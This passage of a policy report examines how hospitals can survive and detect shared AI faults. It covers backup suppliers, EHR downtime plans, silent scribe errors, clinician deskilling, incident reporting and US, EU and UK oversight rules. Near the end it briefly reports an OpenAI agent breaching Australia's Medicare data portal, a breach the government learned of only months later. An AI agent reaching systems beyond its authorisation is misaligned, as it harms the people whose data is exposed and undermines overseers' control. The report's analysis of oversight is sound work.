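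These problems were more common between systems inside one facility than between separate health care providers. This is weak evidence for giving neighboring hospitals different suppliers rather than giving each hospital two. Systems inside a hospital exchange far more data than separate hospitals do, and the study counted reports rather than errors per exchange. In another study in the review, Howe and colleagues attributed a larger share of events to interoperability, 102 of 557, or about 18%.

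A fault of this kind caused the wrong drug codes at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The fault was in a connection between record systems, which an organization with only one system would not have needed.

But a single system doesn't always make patients safer. Li and colleagues also describe a study by Reed and colleagues of 241,510 hospital patients with diabetes. After 17 hospitals introduced an inpatient record system that shared information with the outpatient one, emergency visits and readmissions in the 30 days after discharge hardly changed.

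An institution that adds a second supplier must also approve and test its product. According to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026), a bank must check the supplier, assess its security, agree on how it will handle data, and set up access controls before trying a new model on the bank's own data. The bank must then update its tests as its work changes. A hospital has similar duties toward patient data, and a small one may have only a few people to carry them out.

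A hospital also cannot assume that instructions written for one model will work on another. Blier-Wong cites an experiment in which rewording the same insurance data changed predictive performance. A scribe company that switches to its backup model during an outage could therefore keep its service running while the notes get worse, unless it has tested the backup with its own templates. It would need to test again with each new version of either model.

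Replacing a supplier completely is harder still. A hospital can add a second AI scribe fairly cheaply because the scribe's main output is a note. But leaving Epic's record system would cost a large health system hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so a second supplier is rarely a realistic backup for record systems.

### When a second supplier is worth having

As protection against outages, a second supplier makes most sense for work that can't wait and that staff can't easily do by hand. A scribe often doesn't meet these conditions, because a doctor can type the note. The backup should run on a different cloud and be able to use a different model, and the contract should require the supplier to announce changes to either. The hospital also needs to use the backup regularly for real work. When Microsoft switched to backup equipment in August 2026, Dragon Copilot did not immediately start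 working again for every doctor.

A backup must also prevent more harm during outages than it causes through everyday use. Suppose a hospital's main system is down on 1% of days and a backup would cover nine-tenths of them. The hospital gains about three days of service a year but must maintain the connection between the two systems every day. If the connection's average daily harm is more than about 0.9% of the harm from a day's outage, the hospital is safer without the backup. This favors simple backups that exchange little data with the main system.

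A second model protects against mistakes only if it makes them on different patients than the first, which a hospital has to measure on its own cases. Someone also needs time to investigate when the two models disagree. A second model works best where the hospital has a safe response to disagreement, as the Swedish railway did with its red signals. A pharmacist can hold a prescription for ten minutes while someone calls the doctor, but a surgeon in the middle of an operation may not be able to wait.

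A check that uses a different kind of evidence will often catch more errors than a second model of the same kind. Two AI scribes that receive the same muffled recording may both miss the word "stop", whereas the patient knows what the doctor said. If a hospital can afford either a second scribe or a nurse who reads the medication list back to each patient before they leave, the nurse is probably the better check.

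## How can a hospital keep working when a shared AI system fails?

If a hospital has no second AI supplier, or both suppliers fail together, it has to work without the tool. Hospitals already plan for losing their electronic health records (EHRs). Under those plans, staff keep the functions that patients need immediately and give up the ones they can do without, an approach called graceful degradation.

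### What hospitals prepare for an EHR outage

The US government publishes its advice in the SAFER guides (Safety Assurance Factors for EHR Resilience), checklists that hospitals use to assess their own systems. Sittig, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) cut the number of recommended practices from 147 to 88 and added advice on AI, as they describe in *Revisions to the Safety Assurance Factors for Electronic Health Record Resilience (SAFER)*. The guide to outages is *Contingency Planning* (2025), from ONC, the federal office that coordinates health technology.

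When a hospital's EHR stops working, someone has to declare a downtime, which tells every ward to change how it works. ONC recommends a written policy that states when to declare one and who then takes charge of patient care and the repair. Each ward should have a paper copy. Managers also need a way to reach staff without using the hospital's network, such as a list of cell phone numbers, because email and internet phones may have failed too.

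When the main system is down, a nurse can check a patient's allergies in a read-only viewer, which shows a separate copy of the records. ONC recommends updating the copy at least once an hour. If the last update was at 9:15, the viewer won't show a dose given at 9:40, so the nurse has to ask before giving another. The viewer also must not have the fault that stopped the main system. One that ran on Windows computers with Falcon would probably have crashed too in July 2024.

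Staff write new orders and record doses on paper. ONC advises each ward to keep enough forms for at least eight hours, longer than most of the CrowdStrike disruptions lasted. It also advises large hospitals to have a backup site more than 50 miles away that can take over the whole EHR within eight hours, and ideally to activate it within the first two hours of an outage. A hospital with only eight hours of forms would run out if it waited two hours and then took nearly eight to start the site.

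When the EHR returns, staff have to enter the paper records into it. ONC recommends entering orders as coded data as well as scanning the pages. Software that checks for dangerous drug combinations can't read scanned handwriting. Staff must also match the temporary numbers of patients who arrived during the outage to their permanent records. Engineers then restart the links to the laboratory and pharmacy. ONC warns that if they do this badly, the systems can lose or corrupt messages in transit without an alert.

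In slides on cyberattacks, the American Hospital Association (2025) also recommends that hospitals plan by region, with agreements to lend each other staff and equipment and take each other's patients. It warns that neighboring hospitals will come under strain too. Such agreements help much less when the neighbors have lost the same system.

### How many hospitals are ready?

Since 2022, hospitals in a Medicare program have had to confirm every year that they have reviewed the SAFER guides. They can confirm this without following much of the guides' advice, but even the review takes a lot of work. CHIME, an association of hospital technology executives, asked for at least two more years before its members had to use the 2025 versions, because hospitals had already spent "millions of dollars and hours" on the older ones.

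The US evidence on outage plans is old. HIPAA Journal describes a 2014 survey of 400 hospitals by the health department's inspector general. Nearly all the hospitals reported having a written plan, and about two-thirds reported that it met the federal requirements covered by the survey. A more detailed study, *Bridging Global Frameworks and Local Practice*, used an earlier edition of the SAFER guides to assess six public hospitals in Kuwait. On average, the hospitals had fully implemented 68% of the recommended practices for outages. Across all the guides, the share of practices fully implemented ranged from 32% at the worst hospital to 68% at the best.

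A hospital may have a plan but be unable to carry it out. ONC says many hospitals probably employ people who don't know how to work on paper, and it recommends at least one unannounced drill a year. Neither survey covers AI or shows how well staff would cope.

### Working without a scribe, a triage score or an order tool

ONC's *Organizational Responsibilities* (2025) extends the same approach to AI, recommending that hospitals have a procedure for continuing any work that depends on AI when the AI is unavailable. It also recommends giving everyone in the IT department written instructions for switching the AI off and the authority to do so at any hour.

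ONC leaves the details to each hospital. The table gives possible details for three tools. The triage score ranks patients in an emergency department by how urgently they need a doctor. The order tool sends routine orders, such as repeat blood tests, without waiting for a doctor to approve each one.

| Tool | What the hospital loses | Minimum safe service | Who switches it off | How staff recover missed work |
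|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribe | Draft notes, and any orders the scribe captures from the conversation | The doctor writes down the diagnosis, changes to medicines and next steps before seeing another patient | Any doctor for their own visits, or IT staff for the whole hospital | Process saved recordings later and compare the drafts with the doctor's short notes |
| Triage score | The ranking of waiting patients | A nurse ranks patients by vital signs and symptoms, using a printed scale | The senior doctor or nurse on duty, or IT staff after warning them | Reassess everyone still waiting, then review patients who went home |
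| Automated order tool | Routine orders, and certainty about which ones arrived | Staff enter urgent orders by hand and confirm them by phone | IT staff or a pharmacist, immediately | Compare the tool's log with what each department received |

The scribe is the easiest to do without because most of a note can wait. After the Dragon Copilot outage of February 2026, Microsoft recovered most of the missing notes from saved recordings. But if a doctor has already ordered a blood test by hand, the scribe may capture the same order from the recording and send it again, so hospitals should turn off automatic orders when they process old recordings. An outage can also make a clinic run late if it has used the time the scribe saves to book more patients. If the scribe saves four minutes a visit, a doctor with 20 visits will finish 80 minutes late without it.

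The main danger with a triage score is that a missing score looks like a low one. QRISK2 had this kind of fault when it treated an empty box as the absence of a disease. The screen should show that the score is unavailable, and patients without one should not drop to the bottom of the list.

An order tool can fail halfway through sending a batch. Suppose it sends 50 orders and only 45 arrive. If staff resend all 50, 45 patients have duplicate orders, and if they resend none, five patients don't get theirs. A second blood test is a nuisance, but a second dose of a blood thinner could be dangerous. ONC recommends logging every use of an AI system, including the version, time, patient, input and output. Staff can use that log to find the five missing orders.

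ONC's rule on switching AI off favors speed. A technician who learns at 3 a.m. that a tool is ordering the wrong drug can stop it without waiting for a committee. But the technician may not know who depends on the AI, such as an emergency department that has only one triage nurse that night because it relies on an AI triage score. ONC also advises hospitals to name a few senior people, such as the head of pharmacy, who can approve urgent changes to the EHR. The technician could stop the tool and then call one of these people, who would decide when it is safe to turn it on again.

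### When the old way of working is gone

These fallbacks assume that the hospital can go back to working as it did before. People who work on medical AI in England doubt this, according to *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024), which draws on 40 interviews with 35 people between August 2019 and August 2021. Seventeen of them were regulators or set national standards, and most of the others were clinicians, hospital managers and staff of AI companies.

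They worried about what Macrae calls failure cascades, in which a problem spreads through a patient's care faster than anyone can step in. One cause would be the sudden loss of an important AI system, either through a technical fault or because its maker had gone out of business. Hospitals redesign care around what a particular system does. For instance, if software reads a scan in seconds, the patient can learn the result before leaving the room instead of waiting several weeks. If that system is lost, another company's product may not fit the new arrangement, and the staff and appointments that supported the old arrangement may no longer exist.

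Suppose an eye clinic scans 60 patients a day, an AI system reads the scans, and the clinic has enough specialists to read 20 a day. If the AI stops for five days, 200 scans go unread. The AI can read them within minutes of restarting, but the patients have gone home, so someone has to contact those who need treatment. An unnoticed error would be much harder to recover from. If the AI had been missing a disease for 20 working days, people would have to reread 1,200 scans, which would take the clinic's specialists 60 working days even if they read nothing else.

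Macrae calls the remedy "failure isolators", features that help people spot a failure and keep it from spreading. One regulator wanted each AI system to have "a very, very specific function", which makes it easier to check and replace. For the eye clinic, an isolator might be a rule that lets the AI move patients up the waiting list but not discharge them. Some of the clinicians would limit AI to conditions that doctors have several chances to catch, because a patient the software labels normal may not get a second look.

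The interviews are evidence of what informed people expected, not of how often cascades happen. Macrae finished them before hospitals began using language models to write notes, and the interviewees mostly discussed software that reads medical images. The argument still applies to an AI scribe if a clinic has let its typists go or shortened its appointments.

### What could reveal a silent error?

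ONC's guide to outages covers systems that are unavailable or unacceptably slow. An AI scribe can leave out the word "stop" while running at normal speed, so hospitals also need a way to trigger their response when a system is working but making errors.

A hospital can regularly check a sample of the AI's output, but a small sample can easily miss a fault. Suppose 1% of an AI scribe's notes normally contain a serious error, and a faulty update raises this to 3%. In a sample of 200 notes, reviewers should find about two errors before the update and six after it. If they raise the alarm at six or more, they will miss the fault almost half the time. With a sample of 1,000 notes and an alarm at 19 errors, they will catch the fault about 99% of the time and have a false alarm in fewer than 1% of reviews. Reviewing 1,000 notes at five minutes each takes more than 80 hours.

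Test cases with known answers need less labor. A hospital could record actors playing a doctor and a patient, run the recordings through the scribe every morning, and have a program check that each draft lists ibuprofen as stopped. One successful test proves little, because a language model can get the same recording right one day and wrong the next. If a fault affects one note in 50, running 30 recordings a day has a 45% chance of revealing it on the first day and a 95% chance within five days.

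ONC recommends running such tests regularly on the live system that staff use for patients. A test on a separate copy can miss faults in the connections, just as hand-typed test data would have missed the fault in QRISK2. Test cases also cover only the problems people thought to include. They would not have shown that COVID-19 was about to increase alerts from Epic's sepsis model.

A third approach is to limit what the software can do by itself. An order tool could stop sending orders if it produced twice as many in an hour as usual, or if a dose was outside the normal range. There should be a lower limit too, since a sudden drop in the orders reaching radiology could have revealed the lost orders at the veterans' hospital in Spokane. When the tool reaches a limit, it should stop and call a person, who can judge whether the software is wrong or the hospital is unusually busy.

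Hospitals shouldn't rely on an AI system's own confidence to flag its errors. A common design sends a case to a doctor whenever the software's confidence is low. A technologist whom Macrae interviewed pointed out that neural networks, the kind of software behind most modern AI, can be highly confident and wrong. This design would not send those errors to a doctor.

### Introducing changes slowly

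Hospitals can also reduce the number of faults that reach them. Suppliers already release some updates in stages, as CrowdStrike now does, and a hospital can add its own stage by trying a new version in one clinic first. New products often spread in stages too. For example, Ochsner Health in Louisiana was the first to go live with Epic's new AI tool for office visits, which pulls information from patients' records (Hughes, 2026, *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool*). Hospitals that adopt the tool later can learn from any problems at Ochsner.

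A trial in one clinic catches common faults much better than rare ones. A fault that affects one visit in 1,000 has a 39% chance of occurring at least once in the first 500 visits, and a 95% chance in about 3,000, and someone still has to recognize it. A safer trial runs the new version in the background, where its answers can't affect care, and compares them with doctors' decisions. Some of Macrae's interviewees called systems in this role "ghost third readers" of medical scans.

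A hospital or its supplier can also stay on a fixed version of a model until it has tested the next one, although suppliers eventually retire old versions. If a new version causes trouble, they can roll back to the previous one, but only if someone has kept everything that belonged to it, including the instructions, note templates and data mappings. ONC recommends backing up an EHR's settings before every upgrade. Rolling back doesn't repair records that the faulty version has already written, such as the wrong drug codes at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

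The simplest precaution is to leave a feature off. *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features* (Diaz, 2026) reports that Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, is holding back 50 of the AI features in its record system and plans to introduce them gradually, with clinical oversight. If notes or orders go wrong after one new feature is added, staff know to check that feature first, which they couldn't do if all 50 had arrived together. *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026) reports that technology leaders at other health systems, including Mass General Brigham, also still refuse some uses of AI.

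Penn State Health, which runs six hospitals in Pennsylvania, is doing nearly the opposite. It is moving from Oracle's record system to Epic's in the last quarter of 2026 and plans to adopt Epic's entire set of AI tools, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Penn State Health is adopting Epic’s entire AI suite*. It hopes to improve patients' and clinicians' experience, and it may get the benefits years before Memorial. But its staff will be learning the new record system and the AI at the same time, so they may struggle to tell which is causing a problem. They will also have little experience using the new system without AI.

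A faulty AI feature harms fewer patients at once if some hospitals wait to turn it on. But if every hospital waits, nobody finds the faults. Large academic hospitals are better able to go first because they have more people to run tests. In its advice on AI, ONC tells small organizations to wait for better evidence.

### Can people still do the work?

Every fallback assumes that staff can do the work when the AI stops. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from a study of four Polish centers that began using AI in late 2021 to point out possible growths during colonoscopies (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction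 with those done without it in the three months after.

The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) before the centers introduced AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

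But something other than AI may have caused the drop. The centers did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors were much busier and may have been more tired or hurried. Doctors who used AI in the second period found an adenoma in 25.3% of colonoscopies, below the 28.4% they had found without it in the first period. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, the AI should have made up for it, so the patients or working conditions had probably changed too. The study is a reason to take skill loss seriously, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is.

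Having doctors work without AI from time to time may not be enough to maintain their skills. The Polish doctors were already doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without it, and if AI did cause the drop, that much practice did not prevent it.

People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill themselves. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The experiment covered one short task outside medicine, so it can't show what happens over years of training. But hospitals will increasingly employ doctors who never learned to write notes without an AI scribe and so can't go back to doing it when the scribe fails.

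Hospitals could measure the problem by including AI in their yearly downtime drills. An emergency department might hide the triage score for a shift, have a nurse rank the patients, and let a second nurse watch the score for anyone in danger. Nurses could also record their own ranking of a few patients every day before they see the score. This uses some of the time the AI was supposed to save, but it keeps the nurses in practice, and a sudden rise in disagreements between their rankings and the AI's scores could be the first sign of a silent error.

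## Who would detect a shared AI fault, and who could order it fixed?

A hospital can find a frequent fault by testing its own AI, but a rare one may become visible only when someone combines reports from many hospitals. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use the same AI scribe to write 20,000 notes a year, and a fault in the scribe harms one patient for every 10,000 notes. Each hospital would have about two harmed patients a year, which could easily pass for bad luck, but the hospitals together would have about 2,000.

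If staff report 5% of these harms, they will file 100 reports a year. In a typical year, about 905 of the hospitals will file no report, 90 will file one, and five will file two or more. Hardly any hospital will have enough reports to notice a pattern.

Even someone with access to all 100 reports could miss the pattern, because only about eight arrive each month. If a national database normally receives 100 reports a month about AI notes of every kind, random variation will often move the total by ten, so eight more will not stand out. They would stand out if the database sorted reports by product, version and type of error. If this version normally gets one report a month about an omitted instruction, chance alone would produce eight or more in a month only about once in 100,000 months.

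An investigator comparing products also needs to know how much hospitals use each one. An AI scribe with 100 reports from 20 million notes has five reports per million, while one with 50 reports from 2 million notes has 25 per million. Even then, the comparison is fair only if staff are equally likely to report problems with both.

### What a report needs to include

For the 100 reports to reveal the fault, each one has to contain enough detail to match it with the others.

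| Information | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Supplier, product, and versions of the application and the model | Grouping reports of the same fault, including reports about rival products that use the same model |
| Date and time of the note | Matching the error to an update when the hospital doesn't know the version |
| Note template, local settings and EHR release | Telling a supplier's fault from a hospital's own |
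| Recording or transcript, AI draft and signed note | Finding the step at which the mistake entered |
| Type of error, chosen from a fixed list | Separating omitted instructions from invented symptoms |
| Harm to the patient, and how staff found the mistake | Deciding how urgent the problem is |
| One event number on every copy of the report | Avoiding counting the same patient twice |

A nurse could not fill in most of this. Someone who treats a patient for internal bleeding three weeks after a clinic visit may report a medication error without knowing that an AI scribe wrote the visit note. The software should therefore fill in the technical details from the kind of log that ONC already recommends. Keeping the audio recording is harder because some suppliers delete it.

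The companies behind the scribe don't have all the information either. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge is split along an AI supply chain. The developer of a model knows many of its weaknesses but not how customers will use it. The company that adapts the model for a particular job is often smaller and less technically capable. The final user understands the job best but may know nothing about the model's weaknesses. Companies may keep a known risk confidential or not realize they have created one, and some risks arise only when two companies' technologies interact. In the scribe example, the hospital knows that a patient bled and the supplier knows that it changed the model on March 3, but someone has to put the two facts together.

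### Where a report goes in the United States

A nurse who suspects a fault in the AI scribe would normally report it first through the hospital's incident-reporting system, and a safety officer would review the report. The hospital may then send the report to a patient safety organization, which collects reports from its members and looks for patterns. Congress created this arrangement in 2005 and made the reports confidential and largely unusable in lawsuits so that hospitals would be willing to share them.

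Membership in a patient safety organization is voluntary, and there are dozens of these organizations. If the 100 reports were split evenly among 50 of them, each would have two. The organizations can send data without names to a national network of databases, but removing the details that identify a hospital can also make a fault harder to identify. A patient safety organization can warn its members, but it cannot order a supplier to fix a fault.

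The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does have that power over medical devices. If a device may have contributed to a death, a hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It must also tell the manufacturer about serious injuries. The manufacturer generally has 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. The FDA publishes these reports in a searchable database called MAUDE, and it can order a recall if a device is likely to cause serious harm.

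Much of the AI in hospitals is not legally a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software, including programs for administrative work, many electronic health records, and some tools that advise doctors, provided the doctor can independently review the reasons for the advice. Software that analyzes medical images is still a device. Suppliers generally market AI scribes as documentation tools that fall outside the device rules. Anyone can voluntarily report a problem with a scribe to the FDA, but the supplier is not required to report it.

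In practice, a hospital with a faulty AI scribe would probably call the supplier, which may be the quickest way to get it fixed. The supplier is also the one organization likely to hear from all the affected hospitals. But unless the product is a medical device or the contract says otherwise, the supplier may not have to tell its other customers. Cerner's customers had discussed the unknown queue on a help forum for six years before it surprised the Spokane hospital.

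### Where a report goes in England

England has a more direct route. National Health Service (NHS) staff record incidents in a local system or on a website, and the reports go to one national service, Learn from Patient Safety Events, so all 100 reports about the scribe would end up there. A national team reviews the records and can issue alerts that NHS organizations must act on.

Reports about medical devices also go to the MHRA, the UK regulator that told TPP to disable QRISK2. Since June 2025, manufacturers selling devices in Britain have had to report a serious incident within 15 days, within 10 if someone has died, and within 2 if there is a serious threat to public health.

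The same AI scribe may count as a medical device in England but not in the US. NHS England advised in 2025 that a scribe that uses generative AI to summarize a visit probably qualifies, whereas one that only transcribes may not. This gives the MHRA some authority over products that the FDA doesn't usually review. But a single national database can't by itself show which version of a scribe wrote a note, so England still depends on what staff enter.

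### Missing and unusable reports

Hospital staff report only a small share of patient harm. The US health department's inspector general compared Medicare patients' medical records with hospitals' incident reports and found in 2012 that staff had not reported 86% of harmful events. Often they did not think the event was something to report. At that rate, the scribe example would produce 280 reports instead of 100. But 100 may be more realistic for an AI error, because staff have to notice both that the patient was harmed and that software was involved.

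Many of the reports staff do file are hard to use. Palojoki, Saranto and colleagues (2021), in *Classification of Electronic Health Record–Related Patient Safety Incidents*, collected incident reports from a large Finnish university hospital for the six months before and after it began installing a new record system. Reports related to electronic records rose from 82 to 501. The researchers rejected 74 of the 501 (14.8%), mainly because those reports contained too little information to classify.

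The other 427 reports included 96 about connections between systems or parts of a system, 89 about medication and only eight about outages. This suggests that staff can report quieter failures when they notice them. But the hospital's reporting tool was not connected to the record system, so it could not add the software version or the order in question. Safety and informatics experts read every report in full to find the relevant ones. The team then needed seven rounds of revision to agree on categories. Two reviewers using the final categories agreed on 97.7% of cases, so consistent classification is possible, but no international standard exists for it. A national service with thousands of reports a day could not have experts read each one.

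The opposite problem occurs when a database attaches a precise label to a vague account. The OECD database's entry about complaints from Kaiser clinicians names the AI scribe but not its version. It lists the type of harm as physical injury, although the text describes only corrections to notes and a possible risk to patients. A researcher who counted injuries from these labels would include an event in which nobody was known to be hurt.

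Contracts used to keep some reports from spreading. *Health IT and Patient Safety*, a 2012 report by the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, warned that confidentiality clauses in suppliers' contracts could discourage hospitals from sharing information about safety problems, including pictures of a confusing screen. Some contracts also shifted liability for software errors to the user. The Cures Act ended most of the confidentiality restrictions for companies with federally certified health software. These companies can't stop customers from discussing a product's safety, and can restrict screenshots only in limited ways.

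A scribe company that sells no certified software isn't bound by that ban. A hospital could ask for a contract that lets it tell other customers about faults and requires the supplier to pass on what those customers have found. A large health system may be able to insist on this, but a rural hospital with 25 beds probably can't.

### Would the new AI laws help?

Several governments now require AI companies to report incidents, but most of these rules would not cover the scribe that harms 2,000 patients.

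The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents, which include malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health. Suppliers must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten if someone died. The high-risk list includes emergency triage systems but not AI scribes that only draft notes. If a high-risk system is also a medical device, suppliers report harm to patients under the device rules instead.

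Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, reports that EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement on May 7, 2026 to defer the main obligations for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The deal still needed formal adoption when Shelby wrote in July. Since the duty to report applies to high-risk systems, the delay in practice postpones most of that duty too.

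Since August 2025, a separate part of the Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The requirement could cover the scribe's fault if it came from such a model and seriously harmed patients in Europe. But the harm would first have to be known to the developer, which may be two companies removed from the hospital.

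California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a model that commits a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. The scribe harms far more than 50 people, but a missing word in a clinical note fits none of these categories. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline.

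| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Would it cover the scribe? |
|---|---|---|
| US reporting for medical devices | In force | Only if the scribe counts as a device |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main obligations deferred to 2027 and 2028 under the May 2026 deal | Probably not, if it only drafts notes |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Possibly, if the model caused serious harm in Europe and its developer found out |
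| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | No |

The US is cutting what suppliers must disclose about clinical AI. Since January 2025, certified record systems offering a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, have had to give users 31 pieces of information about it. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built and paid for the tool, the data it was trained on, its known risks, its performance, and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

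In October 2026, ONC finalized a rule, HTI-5, that removes these requirements. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the whole package is supposed to save $1.55 billion. Most of it takes effect on December 27, 60 days after publication, and the rest on January 1, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

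According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC justified the proposed change by citing a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit from the disclosures and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first reason has some force, since a label that nobody reads doesn't protect patients. The final rule was also milder than the proposal in other respects. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, but Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that it removed 14 and revised seven.

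The disclosures would not have revealed the scribe's fault, because they covered predictive tools and did not require anyone to report incidents. But they included information a hospital could use to start an investigation, such as how the developer had tested the tool and on which patients. Hospitals will now have to obtain that information through their contracts.

### Three months without notice

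A government can also learn of an AI incident long after the company does. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November 2026, reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

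The breach involved one company's agent, not a clinical fault shared by many hospitals, so it is evidence only about delays in notification. The same three-month delay would matter more for the scribe, because a fault that harms 2,000 patients a year would harm another 500 in that time. A 15-day reporting deadline would reduce that to about 80, and a 72-hour deadline to about 16, if the regulator or supplier stopped the fault as soon as the report arrived.

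These deadlines usually start when the company learns of the problem. Most of the harm from a silent error can occur before then, as it did during the years when nobody noticed QRISK2's faulty table. A strict deadline therefore helps most when hospitals have a good way to find faults and report them to the supplier.

### How financial regulators supervise suppliers

Banks and insurers also depend on a few technology companies, and European and British regulators now oversee some of those companies directly. The Bank of England's *The Regulators' approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) justifies this oversight on the grounds that a supplier can become so important that no single customer can monitor or manage the risk it poses to everyone else. A bank can write a good contract and test its own backups, but it can't see how many other banks would fail at the same moment.

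The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial companies to manage technology risks, test their systems and report incidents, and it lets regulators designate suppliers as critical. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the EU's three financial authorities chose these suppliers. They collected the registers in which companies list their technology contracts, then judged how important each supplier was to the financial system, whether it supported essential work, and how easily customers could replace it. Suppliers could object before the decision became final.

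The authorities designated 19 companies in November 2025. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that these include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. At a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, officials said that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies had shown interest in joining, but gave no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reports only that the law could eventually apply to AI companies.

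An AI developer can be hard to spot in a register of contracts, because a bank may rent its model through Microsoft's cloud or buy a product from another company that does. Morgan Lewis (2025), a law firm, suggests that regulators could examine such hidden suppliers by looking at how designated companies manage their subcontractors. The firm notes that the list of designated companies omits some that are arguably critical, and that a global outage on the day the list was published showed how much services depend on a wider set of suppliers. The authorities will update the list every year.

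A lead overseer for each supplier can demand information, carry out inspections, make non-binding recommendations and, in some circumstances, impose fines. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or stop using its service. That is a drastic step when a bank has no alternative, so the threat is weakest against the suppliers that are hardest to replace.

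PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the number of overseers at about 30, fewer than two for each designated company, although staff from national authorities join the examination teams. The biggest suppliers are American, and Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators could still have limited control over cloud companies, even though the list includes some of those companies' EU subsidiaries.

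DORA has started to produce pooled data. The first annual report attributes a third of technology failures to outside suppliers and describes the risk as highly interconnected and international, according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026). No comparable figure exists for AI failures in hospitals.

### Britain's stronger powers

In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, usually on the advice of the Bank of England and two other regulators. The legal test is whether a supplier's failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Regulators look at how many firms use the supplier, how important those firms are, and what the service does for them.

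The rules took effect in January 2025 but apply only to designated suppliers, and for 18 months there were none. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* lists European subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as the first four, designated from July 13, 2026. None is a specialist AI developer. In a January report on AI in financial services, Parliament's Treasury Committee had called for AI and cloud companies to be designated by the end of 2026.

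The Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024) requires these suppliers to assess themselves within three months of designation and every year after that, and to send a version of the annual assessment to their customers. They must also test whether their important services would survive severe but plausible failures, and practice their response to an incident with a sample of customers. The document lists lessons from recent failures, including the need to check updates before releasing them.

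If a serious incident occurs, the supplier must tell both the regulators and the affected firms as soon as practicable. There is no fixed deadline, because the regulators would rather have a quick report than a complete one. The supplier then sends updates when something important changes, and the regulators expect a final report within 30 working days after the problem is resolved. One company objected that a supplier may not know how an incident has affected each customer, and that DORA does not require suppliers to report to regulators directly. The regulators replied that they want reports from both the supplier and its customers because each knows things the other doesn't. Knowledge is divided in the same way in the scribe example.

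The regulators did relax a draft requirement to report any incident that could disrupt a service, after suppliers argued that it would produce far too many reports. Suppliers now report an incident promptly if it has had a real effect or is highly likely to, and include other near misses in their yearly assessments. This is reasonable for outages, because small ones happen constantly. But it could waste the best warning of a silent error, because one doctor who catches a dangerous omission in a draft may have found a fault that other doctors are missing.

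British regulators can direct a critical supplier in writing to take an action or to stop one, so they could in principle order a cloud company to reverse a faulty update.

| | EU finance | UK finance | US health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates critical suppliers | Three financial authorities | The Treasury | No health agency |
| Specialist AI developers designated | None | None | None |
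| Who hears from the supplier after an incident | Its customers, who report to regulators | Its customers and the regulators | The FDA, if the product is a device; otherwise whoever the contract names |
| Power to correct a fault | Recommendations, some fines, and limits on banks' use of the supplier | Binding directions | Recalls of devices; loss of certification for record systems |

### Could hospitals have the same system?

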